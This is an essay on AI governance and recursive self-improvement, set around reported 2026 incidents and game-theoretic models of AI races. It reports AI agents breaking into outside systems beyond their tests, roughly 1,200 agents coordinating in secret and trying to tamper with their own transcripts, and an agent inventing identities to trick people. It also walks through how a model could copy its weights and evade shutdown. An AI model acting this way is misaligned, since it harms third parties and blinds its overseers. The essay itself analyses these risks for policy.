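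Some of these delays are easy to shorten. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the company's response had not been good enough. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that, by his account, OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if one of them uses the internet in an unexpected way. Kwon said this had allowed the company to tell New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours.

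That is a big improvement on 84 days, but the alarm goes to OpenAI, which decides whom to tell. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the parliament that they could choose whether to notify a victim, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. They said they would welcome a law requiring notification, and Australia now plans one.

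### Whose law applied

The server was Australian, the company is American, and the agent probably ran on American machines. Australia bans unauthorized access to computers, and countries commonly apply such bans to hackers abroad who break into machines on their territory. The server's location therefore gave Australia a claim to jurisdiction, but it was much less clear who had committed the offence.

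A lawyer explained in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that a court cannot convict an AI agent because it is not a legal person, and that prosecutors would have to prove that some person or company intended the unauthorized access. OpenAI says the access was unintentional. Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. In November a reporter asked Albanese whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken any law, and he did not answer directly. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, which goes further than either man did. It also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the question has not come before a court.

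The same doubt arises within a single country. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, and Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that the attack would have been a crime if a person had carried it out or if anyone at OpenAI had intended it. It also asks whether OpenAI was criminally reckless, given that the company had co-authored a paper predicting this behaviour.

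A country can close that gap by itself. The review that Albanese's government commissioned suggested an offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if it took no reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone intended the break-in.

Enforcing such a law against a foreign company could be difficult. OpenAI has customers in Australia and was willing to send an executive to Sydney, so an Australian regulator would have some leverage over it. A developer with no business in the country could ignore a fine. The law would also have to cover models that companies use internally. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one, so rules that applied only to AI products on sale in Australia would not have covered it.

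International law does not help much either. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. But the American government presumably knew nothing about this agent in June, and states disagree about how far the duty extends to computer networks.

### The other incidents of 2026

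OpenAI had told roughly 1,200 agents to work on hacking tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. METR later found that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack and made it public on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own.

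For those five days, the public did not know who was responsible. Hugging Face, a company, called the police. If the victim had been a defence ministry, its officials might have spent that time wondering which foreign government had attacked them.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three other organizations, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. The Anadolu Agency reported that this happened during tests Anthropic had misconfigured, the earliest in April, and that a malicious software package published by one model ran on 15 systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic also searched hundreds of millions of conversation records. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the hearing in Sydney that the company had found no similar cases on Australian sites.

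*Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, by Brangham and Norris, reports similar events at Meta. PBS also describes an agent that invented fake identities to trick real people into installing malicious code.

More organizations were probably affected than those in the famous cases. In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six further instances of misbehaviour by its agents, and it has notified "dozens of third parties", though a notice does not necessarily mean that the recipient suffered a break-in.

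None of these incidents involved self-improvement. The agents were taking tests or answering research questions, and none of them built a successor. The incidents don't show whether AI research will speed itself up, or whether an agent could survive an attempt to switch it off. The Medicare agent does not seem to have tried to remain in the system, as OpenAI found no sign that it had established lasting access.

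The incidents are relevant to what might happen if research were automated because they involved models under development, working inside a company, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Automated research would take place in the same setting, with many more such agents. Suppose one run in 100 million ends with a break-in. A company with two billion runs would have 20 break-ins, and one with 20 billion would have 200, even if its agents behaved no worse than before. Better training or alarms could lower the rate, and after 2026 the companies have strong reasons to try.

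The attempt to tamper with transcripts may be the most worrying detail. OpenAI learned about the Medicare break-in only by reviewing old records, and Australia had not noticed it. If an agent had successfully altered those records, the break-in would have gone undetected.

### Models that copy themselves

As far as anyone has reported, the Medicare agent ran entirely on OpenAI's computers, so the company could have stopped it by ending the run. Ending the run would not stop a model that had copied its weights to a machine elsewhere. Chan and colleagues warn that escaped systems might form persistent networks that are hard to contain.

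To replicate itself, a model would have to get hold of its own weights, obtain compute, install itself on it and keep running without anyone shutting it down. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models on simplified versions of these steps in controlled settings, where the success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute cautions that this does not mean a model could replicate itself under real conditions, where it would have to complete the whole sequence and avoid detection.

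A model that succeeds at each of four steps 60% of the time, independently, completes all four in about 13% of attempts. At 5% per step, it would almost never succeed. The rise from 5% to 60% is therefore proportionally larger for the whole sequence than for any single step, but most attempts would still fail. Twenty attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one success if the early failures alerted nobody, though they probably would alert somebody. The 13% figure is also likely too high, because the real steps are harder than the simplified ones.

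A model's size is another obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending that out of a data centre takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, it takes about nine days, which gives the security team a reasonable chance of noticing. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025. The copy would also need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, so it could not run on a laptop. To rent such expensive chips, a model would need money and probably a plausible identity.

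These defences depend on the weights being secret. An agent that runs on an open-weight model does not need to steal them, since anyone can download them. That agent would usually be less capable than the best closed ones, but it could skip what may be the hardest step.

A copy is also legally harder to shut down when it runs on machines abroad. The company that owns the machines could switch it off, and that company's government could order it to do so, but they would first need to know where the copy was. If there were copies in ten countries, ten governments would have to act, and a copy in a country that acted slowly could start new ones. The scientists at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety recommended shutting down a dangerous system and all its copies immediately, which would require knowing where every copy is.

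### Theft, release and imitation

People can also move a model across a border. A thief who copies a developer's weights has a working model and could retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can't take the copy back, correct its faults or monitor it, and OpenAI's new alarm would not go off for a stolen copy in another country.

When a developer publishes the weights, people in every country can do all this legally. Publication also benefits outside researchers, who can study the model, and countries without a frontier developer, which can use it on their own terms. But nobody can undo publication. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, the weights are already on thousands of computers.

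The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on hacking tasks, while Epoch AI's general estimate is about four months. Suppose a company finds in January that its new model is dangerously good at hacking and gives access only to a few trusted testers. If the usual lag holds, a downloadable model will be about as good sometime between May and August. The company's caution would give defenders some months to repair their systems, but it would not stop the ability from spreading.

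The lag between closed and open models may well be longer in practice. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests, so an open model may match a closed one on a benchmark and still be worse at real work. The estimates also cover only models that outsiders can test. If companies start keeping their best models for internal research, the true gap could be much wider than four months, and nobody outside could measure it. The lag also depends on open-weight developers continuing to publish their models, which they may stop doing.

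Ideas can spread even when the weights stay secret. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and a developer can train its model on answers from another developer's model. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way and had comparable scores on many tests, and let anyone download it. Competitors also benefit from just knowing that an approach works, because they can focus their compute on it.

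A successful method for self-improvement might leak in the same way, but whoever obtained it would still need the hardware to run it. With the same model and a hundredth of OpenAI's compute, a thief could run 200,000 AI researchers instead of Chan and colleagues' 20 million. The thief would also have a hundredth of the compute for experiments, and so would probably fall behind the original developer. But 200,000 is far more than the thousands of people that any frontier company employs, so a shortage of compute might not prevent the thief from starting an intelligence explosion of their own.

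### Harm that needs no computer

If AI helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, shutting down every data centre afterwards would not stop the disease.

Infectious diseases cross borders quickly. The World Health Organization first learned of the COVID-19 outbreak on 31 December 2019, and by 11 March 2020, 71 days later, it had counted cases in 114 countries. By comparison, 84 days passed between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's email. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since nobody was in danger from health statistics, but it suggests that a company would need to notice and report a failure involving biology much faster.

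Much of what a government can do comes before an outbreak, while anyone trying to start one still needs a laboratory and materials. For example, it can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders. Border controls help somewhat after an outbreak starts. New Zealand kept COVID-19 largely out until most of its people had been vaccinated. Its remote island location helped, and it strictly limited travel for about two years. Most countries could not keep the virus out for that long.

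### Switching off the data centres

The strongest reason for calm is that advanced AI depends on physical infrastructure. The most capable models run in large data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Each is in some state's territory, where the police can enter it and the power company can disconnect it. On this view, an AI system is easier to contain than a virus because somebody can always turn it off.

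This is mostly right about training new frontier models, which takes tens of thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed. Copies of an agent scattered across the internet could not easily match that. An agent that had escaped to a few dozen rented chips might commit fraud or break into websites, but it would struggle to build a successor. Recursive self-improvement would therefore happen in large data centres, at least for now, and a government that controls them could stop it.

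The argument gets weaker as less compute is needed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three to six each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take between about 460 and 3,700 chips in three years. Hundreds of companies own that many. An intelligence explosion driven by software would make this happen sooner.

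It is also weaker against many small copies than against one large system. A thousand copies of the trillion-parameter model that needs 13 chips would need 13,000 chips. Spread evenly over 50 countries, that would be 260 in each, a small fraction of an ordinary commercial data centre, and no government would notice them from their electricity use. But at two dollars an hour per chip, the copies would cost over $600,000 a day, so they would need a large income or other people's accounts, both of which leave traces.

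Someone also has to decide to shut the data centre down. In the Medicare case, nobody would have thought of doing so for 54 days. After that, a shutdown might disrupt hospitals and banks whose software ran in the same data centre, so officials would have to be confident that the danger was worse than the outage.

The means of shutting down an AI agent are in the country where its data centre stands. In June 2026 OpenAI could have stopped its agent at any moment, and American authorities could perhaps have ordered it to. Australia could have taken its own portal offline. To do more, it would have had to ask the US government or OpenAI to act, and it did not yet know there was a problem.

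## Why restraint by one country may not protect it

A ban on every AI agent in Australia in June 2026 would not have prevented the break-in to the country's Medicare portal, because the agent responsible was running on OpenAI's computers. Similarly, a country that rules out recursive self-improvement (RSI) gives up the benefits but remains exposed to the mistakes of any country that goes ahead. Two computer scientists at the University of Galway drew the usual conclusion in a 2026 article carried by Stuff South Africa: "Pausing only works if everyone pauses." This is partly right, but how far depends mostly on whether a second project would add to the danger of the first, and on how soon others could catch up with a leader that stopped.

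### When starting pays

At the FAR.AI event in October, RSI was described as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if they both go ahead than if neither does. Some participants, including the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, thought this description was wrong. Conitzer built a small model to find out when it applies.

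In a simple model, two countries each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI). A country that starts gains a benefit of 1, and the other country gains nothing from it. Each start also causes expected damage d to both countries, so if both start, each faces expected damage of 2d. Expected damage is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its severity, measured in the same units as the benefit. For example, if a disaster would do 20 times as much harm as the benefit does good, a 5% chance of disaster makes d equal to 1.

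| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | both get 1 − 2d | A gets 1 − d, B gets −d |
| A holds back | A gets −d, B gets 1 − d | both get 0 |

Starting changes A's result by 1 − d, whatever B does, so A gains by starting if d is below 1. But both countries starting is better than neither starting only if 1 − 2d is above zero, which means d is below 1/2.

At d = 1/4, both countries start and each ends up with 1/2, so there is no dilemma. At d = 3/4, both still start, and each ends up with −1/2 instead of the 0 it would have had if neither had started. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which occurs for any d between 1/2 and 1. At d = 3/2, a country that starts alone loses 1/2 and its neighbour loses 3/2, so starting makes no sense even for a selfish country. Conitzer says most people at the event would have put d much higher than 3/2. If they are right, and the risks add up, RSI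 isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma, and anyone who starts it is mistaken about their own interests.

Even in the dilemma, a country reduces the damage it suffers by holding back alone. At d = 3/4, it suffers damage of 3/4 if only its rival starts, half of what it would suffer if both started. But the benefit it gives up is worth more to it than the damage it avoids.

Conitzer's players choose without influencing each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, disputes that racing is in a country's interest, partly because it makes the country's opponents more likely to race too. The numbers in the table can be used to work out how strong this effect would have to be. At d = 3/4, a country gains a net 1/4 by starting and loses 3/4 if its rival starts. Holding back is therefore better if it lowers the probability that the rival starts by more than 33 percentage points,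 say from 90% to 50%. At d = 0.9, a reduction of 12 percentage points would be enough.

### The flammable house

Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which a second country starting RSI adds no danger. This would be the case if RSI either always ends humanity or never does, and nobody knows which. If both countries start, each then gets 1 − d instead of 1 − 2d.

Suppose the damage d is 3/2. If the other country holds back, starting would mean a loss of 1/2, so it is better to hold back too. If the other country starts, the damage comes anyway, and starting too reduces the loss from 3/2 to 1/2. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one where both countries start and one where neither does, because neither country gains by changing its choice alone.

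Conitzer prefers a story about two tenants who each rent half of a house. The builders cut corners and may have used extremely flammable materials. If they did, one lit candle will burn down the whole house. Both tenants like candles, but a tenant living there alone would never take the risk. If the neighbour lights candles every evening, though, giving them up won't protect the house, so each tenant may as well enjoy them.

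Conitzer finds this outcome crazy, since not lighting candles seems the obvious default, and he thinks people would most likely get there gradually. The tenants have always lit tiny candles without harm. Then one day the shops sell only huge ones, and both tenants light them out of habit. AI developers are likewise used to everyone pressing on, from when the work was less dangerous. The story is too comforting in one respect, because Conitzer assumes that the tenants escape the fire, whereas nobody can leave a world with RSI in it.

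*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which players race however large the catastrophe would be, because a loss that hits everyone cancels out when a player compares racing with holding back. In Conitzer's second game, the loss cancels out only if a country assumes its rival will start. If the rival might hold back, the size of the catastrophe, d, still affects the country's choice.

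Whether risks add up depends on where the danger comes from. If two teams each have a separate 10% chance of causing a disaster through carelessness, the chance that at least one does is 19%. If the danger instead comes from a training method they both use, which has a 10% chance of being fatally flawed, the total stays at 10%. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. The middle row below, which is not in his article, assumes that a second start adds half as much damage as the first.

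| Damage added by a second start | Both gain from starting | Prisoner's Dilemma | Two stable outcomes | Holding back is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | d below 1/2 | d from 1/2 to 1 | never | d above 1 |
| half of d | d below 2/3 | d from 2/3 to 1 | d from 1 to 2 | d above 2 |
| none | d below 1 | never | d above 1 | never |

Fear of defeat can also produce two stable outcomes, even when risks add up fully. Suppose a country would lose a further 2 if its rival had RSI and it did not, for instance because the rival could then dictate terms. If the country thinks d is 2.5, it would still start if it were sure its rival would, and hold back if it were sure its rival wouldn't. In this range, reassurance could be enough to stop both countries. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, reassurance would not be enough, because each country would want to start even if it knew the other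 was holding back.

### The damage to everyone else

Conitzer's game has two players, but the world has about 200 countries. The following extension of his model to n countries is not his. Suppose one country starts, gains 1, and causes damage d to each of n equally exposed countries, including itself. It goes ahead if d is below 1, but the world as a whole gains only if n times d is below 1.

Suppose a project brings a benefit of 1 to the country that starts it and does damage d to each of 200 countries, including that one. The world gains only if d is below 0.005. If d is 0.1, the country that starts the project ends up 0.9 ahead, while the other 199 lose 19.9 between them. For every d between 0.005 and 1, the project is good for that country and bad for the world. This externality makes the risk "global", since the country bears only 1/200 of the damage it causes.

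The gap between a country's own losses and the world's is smaller for the countries most likely to start RSI. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%, so they would suffer about those shares of the deaths in a disaster that struck everyone equally. Benefits can cross borders too. If each of the other 199 countries gained 0.1 from new medicines, the total benefit, including the developer's own, would be 20.9, slightly more than the total damage of 20. Conitzer sets the benefit to others at zero for simplicity. A higher value would make sense for someone who expects RSI to bring cures for everybody, but they would need to explain why the developer would share them.

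A further problem arises when many countries are able to start, even if all of them mean well. Suppose d is above 1 and ten countries estimate it independently, each with a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is below 1. There is then a 65% chance that at least one of them goes ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic country decides for everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes can have been near the frontier, so ten may overstate the number of capable countries today, though cheaper training would raise that number.

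### How a race affects precautions

Countries and companies that go ahead also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams, which could be companies or countries. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

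A working AI is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If one team's AI works, the losing teams each get 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

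s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. With two teams that are bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team settles on s = 1/2, and the chance of a disaster is 50%. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for several cases, all with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If every team knows all of them |
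|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model of a race between teams, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them. It is less likely when skill matters more to winning, because a team then gains relatively little by cutting corners. Surprisingly, knowing where teams stand in the race can also increase the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leading team that knows a rival is close behind.

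Armstrong and colleagues do not consider what happens if only one team refuses to cut corners, but the answer follows from their assumptions. When two bitter enemies know neither team's capabilities, both choose a safety level of 1/2. If one of them instead takes every precaution and the other does not change, the careful team's chance of winning drops from 50% to 12.5%, while the chance of a disaster drops only from 50% to 44%.

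Being careful alone looks much better if the rival finds out and believes it. The rival then needs to cut fewer corners to win, so its best safety level rises to about 0.82 and the chance of a disaster falls to 12%. The careful team wins a third of the time, always safely, whereas in the original race it won safely only a quarter of the time. So in this model, a team can benefit from being careful alone if its rival can see the precautions. This condition is hard to meet because *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will promote secrecy.

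*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. The firms can end up racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A slower pace is harder to maintain when they can't see each other's capabilities. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model ignorance is safer. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, whereas firms that want to hold each other to a slower pace need to see who is speeding up.

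The race model also assumes that some team always builds the AI. It therefore leaves out the option of not building it yet, which is the most important choice for recursive self-improvement.

### What kind of global good this is

A global public good benefits every country if it benefits any, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorted such goods by whose effort they depend on, and a review of the book, Anomaly (2009), gives examples. Defending the Earth against an asteroid depends on the best effort of a single country, and a country able to do it would want to for its own sake. Eradicating polio requires every country to succeed, because the virus survives wherever one fails. Slowing climate change depends on the combined effort of all countries, so a country as small as Monaco makes little difference.

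Other goods depend on mutual restraint, meaning that countries agree not to do something. The usual example is that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Preventing RSI is mostly a good of this kind. One country cannot provide it through its own efforts, and restraint by 20 countries does not make up for one capable country that goes ahead. Eradicating polio has the same problem, but preventing RSI should be easier because only countries with enough chips and expertise have to take part.

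AI Impacts (2016) groups the technical work of making AI safe with asteroid defence, since one country could solve the problem and give everyone the solution. This is true of the research, but every developer would then have to use the solution, even if it made their models slower or more expensive. A country that published a perfect safety method would still be at risk from developers who ignored it.

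In Barrett's scheme, mutual restraint needs no cost sharing but is hard to enforce. AI Impacts finds some hope in the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held even in wars where a nuclear power could have gained by using them against a country that had none. The taboo arose partly because governments understood how serious nuclear war would be, and AI Impacts thinks a similar understanding of AI might produce a similar taboo. But unlike a nuclear explosion, which everybody would know about within hours, recursive self-improvement could look like ordinary research for a long time, even to the people doing it.

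The Montreal Protocol, the agreement to protect the ozone layer, may be a better precedent. Once enough countries had joined, those that stayed out or broke the rules faced trade sanctions. According to Anomaly, Barrett credits the sanctions with preventing countries from benefiting from others' efforts without contributing, and with letting them trust that others would do their part. The tenants in the flammable house lack that trust.

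Anomaly thinks another reason for the success was that the chemicals had cheap substitutes. Fossil fuels had no cheap substitutes at the time, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did much worse. The closest substitute for RSI is AI research that people still direct. If that research would bring most of the same benefits a few years later, a country gives up fairly little by forgoing RSI. But a government that expects RSI to decide who dominates the world would not accept the substitute.

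### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Countries might also stop a rival by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It would threaten to disable the rival's project first, and that threat could deter every country from seeking such dominance. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

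*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting a model to destroying data centres or the supply of chips. It suggests that such a stand-off may develop by default. It also says that a country might sabotage a rival's project even if it trusted the other government's intentions, because it feared the rival would lose control of its AI.

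Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such threats are credible because AI projects are easy targets. Large data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to hide underground, and most developers have poor security. They would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, which they call intelligence recursion. They also stress that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a country practising MAIM would strike before the project succeeded, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme.

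Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a country that gives up its project loses it just as surely as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. In Conitzer's game, they are right if sabotage only returns a country to 0. Sabotage deters more if it also destroys expensive equipment. Suppose d is 3/4, so that starting alone brings a net gain of 1/4, and an attack would leave the country with a loss of 1/2. A one-in-three chance of being attacked in time would then wipe out the expected gain. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a government that isn't deterred would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down.

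It is less clear that a rival would notice in time. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, any plan to stop dangerous projects by force depends on there being a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent superhuman AI. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks the whole process could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Even if they are right, it is hard to tell when the process has begun. A data centre where agents do research under supervision probably looks much the same from outside as one where they work unsupervised. Conitzer says there may be no clear moment when someone "presses the button", though people could create one by defining a clear red line.

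Mistakes could start a war. Rehman and colleagues worry that a government might attack too early because of poor intelligence. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a lead of several months could be enough to provoke strikes on AI infrastructure, and nobody knows how far they would escalate or whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think such a confrontation could be more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, partly because the rules of engagement are far less clear.

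Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that governments would be tempted to attack even if no one had a theory about it. They want governments to discuss in advance what they would not tolerate and to begin with mild forms of sabotage. They also defend some vagueness. American generals have never said exactly how severe a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has seemed eager to test that limit.

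The first part of this answer is convincing. A government that believes its survival is at stake will consider sabotage, so it is better for its rivals to know what would provoke it. Chan and colleagues likewise advise countries to clarify whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated research, and to run war games. But the resulting stand-off would not necessarily be stable. The comparison with cyberattacks is also weak, because a company that automates its research sees this as ordinary work, not as a hostile act like blacking out another country's cities.

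Sabotage is also an option for only a few countries. Most governments could not disable a data centre in the United States or China, and some depend on the services it provides. Such countries would benefit if the great powers held each other back, but would share the damage if the attempt led to war.

### What a leader gains by stopping alone

Suppose the leading country stops without an agreement and the others continue. If they are about four months behind, as the best open-weight models are, they will reach its present level in about that time. The table shows how this affects a dangerous capability the leader would otherwise have reached in a year.

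| What the followers do | Months until they reach the leader's present level | Months until they reach the capability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep up today's pace | 4 | 16 | 4 months |
| Catch up twice as fast, then keep today's pace | 2 | 14 | 2 months |
| Catch up at today's pace, then go half as fast | 4 | 28 | 16 months |

The last row applies if followers depend on the leader. If the leader pauses, they can still copy what it has already done, but after that they have to find out for themselves which ideas work. A pause therefore delays distant capabilities much more than near ones. DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1 suggests that followers are good at catching up, but it is not evidence of how fast they would progress without a leader.

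A four-month lead is short, but it is much longer than Anthropic's two-week wait. It would give developers time to test their best model properly, fix the security holes it finds, and work on safety methods that their followers will also need. A leader could pause for that long without falling behind, because its followers would only have drawn level. If it stops for longer, others will decide how RSI begins. A country can use its lead only once, so timing matters. Stopping just before research becomes fully automatic would probably improve safety more than stopping now, but a leader that waits for the last moment might miss it.

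The Galway scientists' claim is too strong. A pause by one country can delay recursive self-improvement (RSI) by some months, remove the danger posed by that country's own projects and perhaps make its rivals less afraid. It can stop RSI permanently only if the countries behind it cannot develop RSI on their own.

A country that believes d is above 1 may be better off pausing even if no other country does. If the risks from each start add up and there is no extra penalty for coming second, starting does it more harm than good, whatever others do. Its government would then harm itself by saying it would stop only if its rivals did. But if a second start adds little danger, or if the country fears domination by a rival, it might be better off starting once it is certain that the rival will. Even then, it has no reason to start first, so it has good reason to find out whether the rival is really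 going ahead.

A government's estimate of d depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and how bad it thinks the outcome would be. If it accepts Christiano's 50% chance of takeover on the fastest path, d is above 1 if it considers a takeover more than twice as bad as the benefits are good. If it thinks the chance is only 0.15%, like the more sceptical person in the earlier example, the catastrophe would have to be about 670 times as bad for d to be above 1, which isn't an absurd ratio if everyone in the country would die.

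## What governments have done, alone and together

It would help a government to know whether its own companies have started recursive self-improvement (RSI) before it tries to find out whether a rival has. Few laws on advanced AI would give it that information, because legislators mostly wrote them to apply when a company offers a model to customers. Automated AI research happens earlier, and a model that does it might never go on sale.

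### Whether the law reaches research inside a company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how four sets of rules treat internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company. Developers often give their staff a version that complies with any request, and may let it change code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Regulators learn about public models from users, journalists and competitors, but about internal ones only if the company tells them.

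The European Union's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment in the EU. The act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not cover AI that speeds up work on commercial models. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the act, which commits them to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

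On paper this coverage is fairly good, though nobody has tested its limits. A company that used a model only in its American offices might fall outside the act. Regulators also learn much less about internal models. A developer must give them a detailed report, with test results, when it puts a model on the market, but for a model that stays inside the company, they mainly get a high-level description of its safety procedures.

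California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which followed in December, both mention developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send regulators a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter. Both laws require a developer to review its assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could mean hours of use, the number of systems connected to the model or how much staff rely on its output. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

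The table summarizes the rules as Kwon and Casper found them in January 2026. The last row covers a bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

| Rules | Do they cover a model used only inside the company? | What regulators learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, if the company uses it in the EU | A general description of safety procedures, and reports of serious incidents |
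| California's SB 53 | Yes, but "extensive" use has no definition | A quarterly summary, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, if the company develops or runs it at least partly in New York | A quarterly summary, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Federal bill | Arguably, but the main penalty is a ban on release | Code, training data and weights, if officials ask for them |

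The federal bill would give officials the deepest access, but they could not request a model they did not know existed. New York partly solves this by requiring large developers to register every two years, though the register lists the companies and not the models they use internally.

In both states, regulators get the company's own summary, not the test data behind it, and cannot check it independently. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March its abilities could be quite different, even though no single change seemed important enough to report.

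Quarterly summaries would be even less useful in an intelligence explosion. In the accelerating example based on Chan and colleagues' numbers, the fifth and sixth doublings of software quality together take less than three months. A summary that was accurate when the company sent it could therefore describe a model only a quarter as good as the one in use when the next summary arrived.

These laws might not have helped Australia after the Medicare break-in either. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in. If OpenAI had reported it, the law would have allowed state officials to pass the report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but Kwon and Casper mention no duty to tell a foreign government.

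Chan and colleagues conclude that current mandatory reporting either does not adequately cover AI research inside companies or does not specify what to measure. The second problem may be easier to fix. A legislature could require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how quickly their algorithms improve and how they divide spending between people and compute. Economists need the same figures to estimate whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

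The US government has relied mainly on voluntary measures. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a voluntary process under Executive Order 14409. Another voluntary measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. His administration uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, not only AI far beyond human ability.

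The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor who examines a company's internal controls could in principle look at automated research long before a release, an advantage over rules that apply only once a product is released. But no court can enforce the accord, so a company that thought it was about to fall behind could ignore the auditor and risk little more than its reputation.

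### The United Nations and the Call for Control

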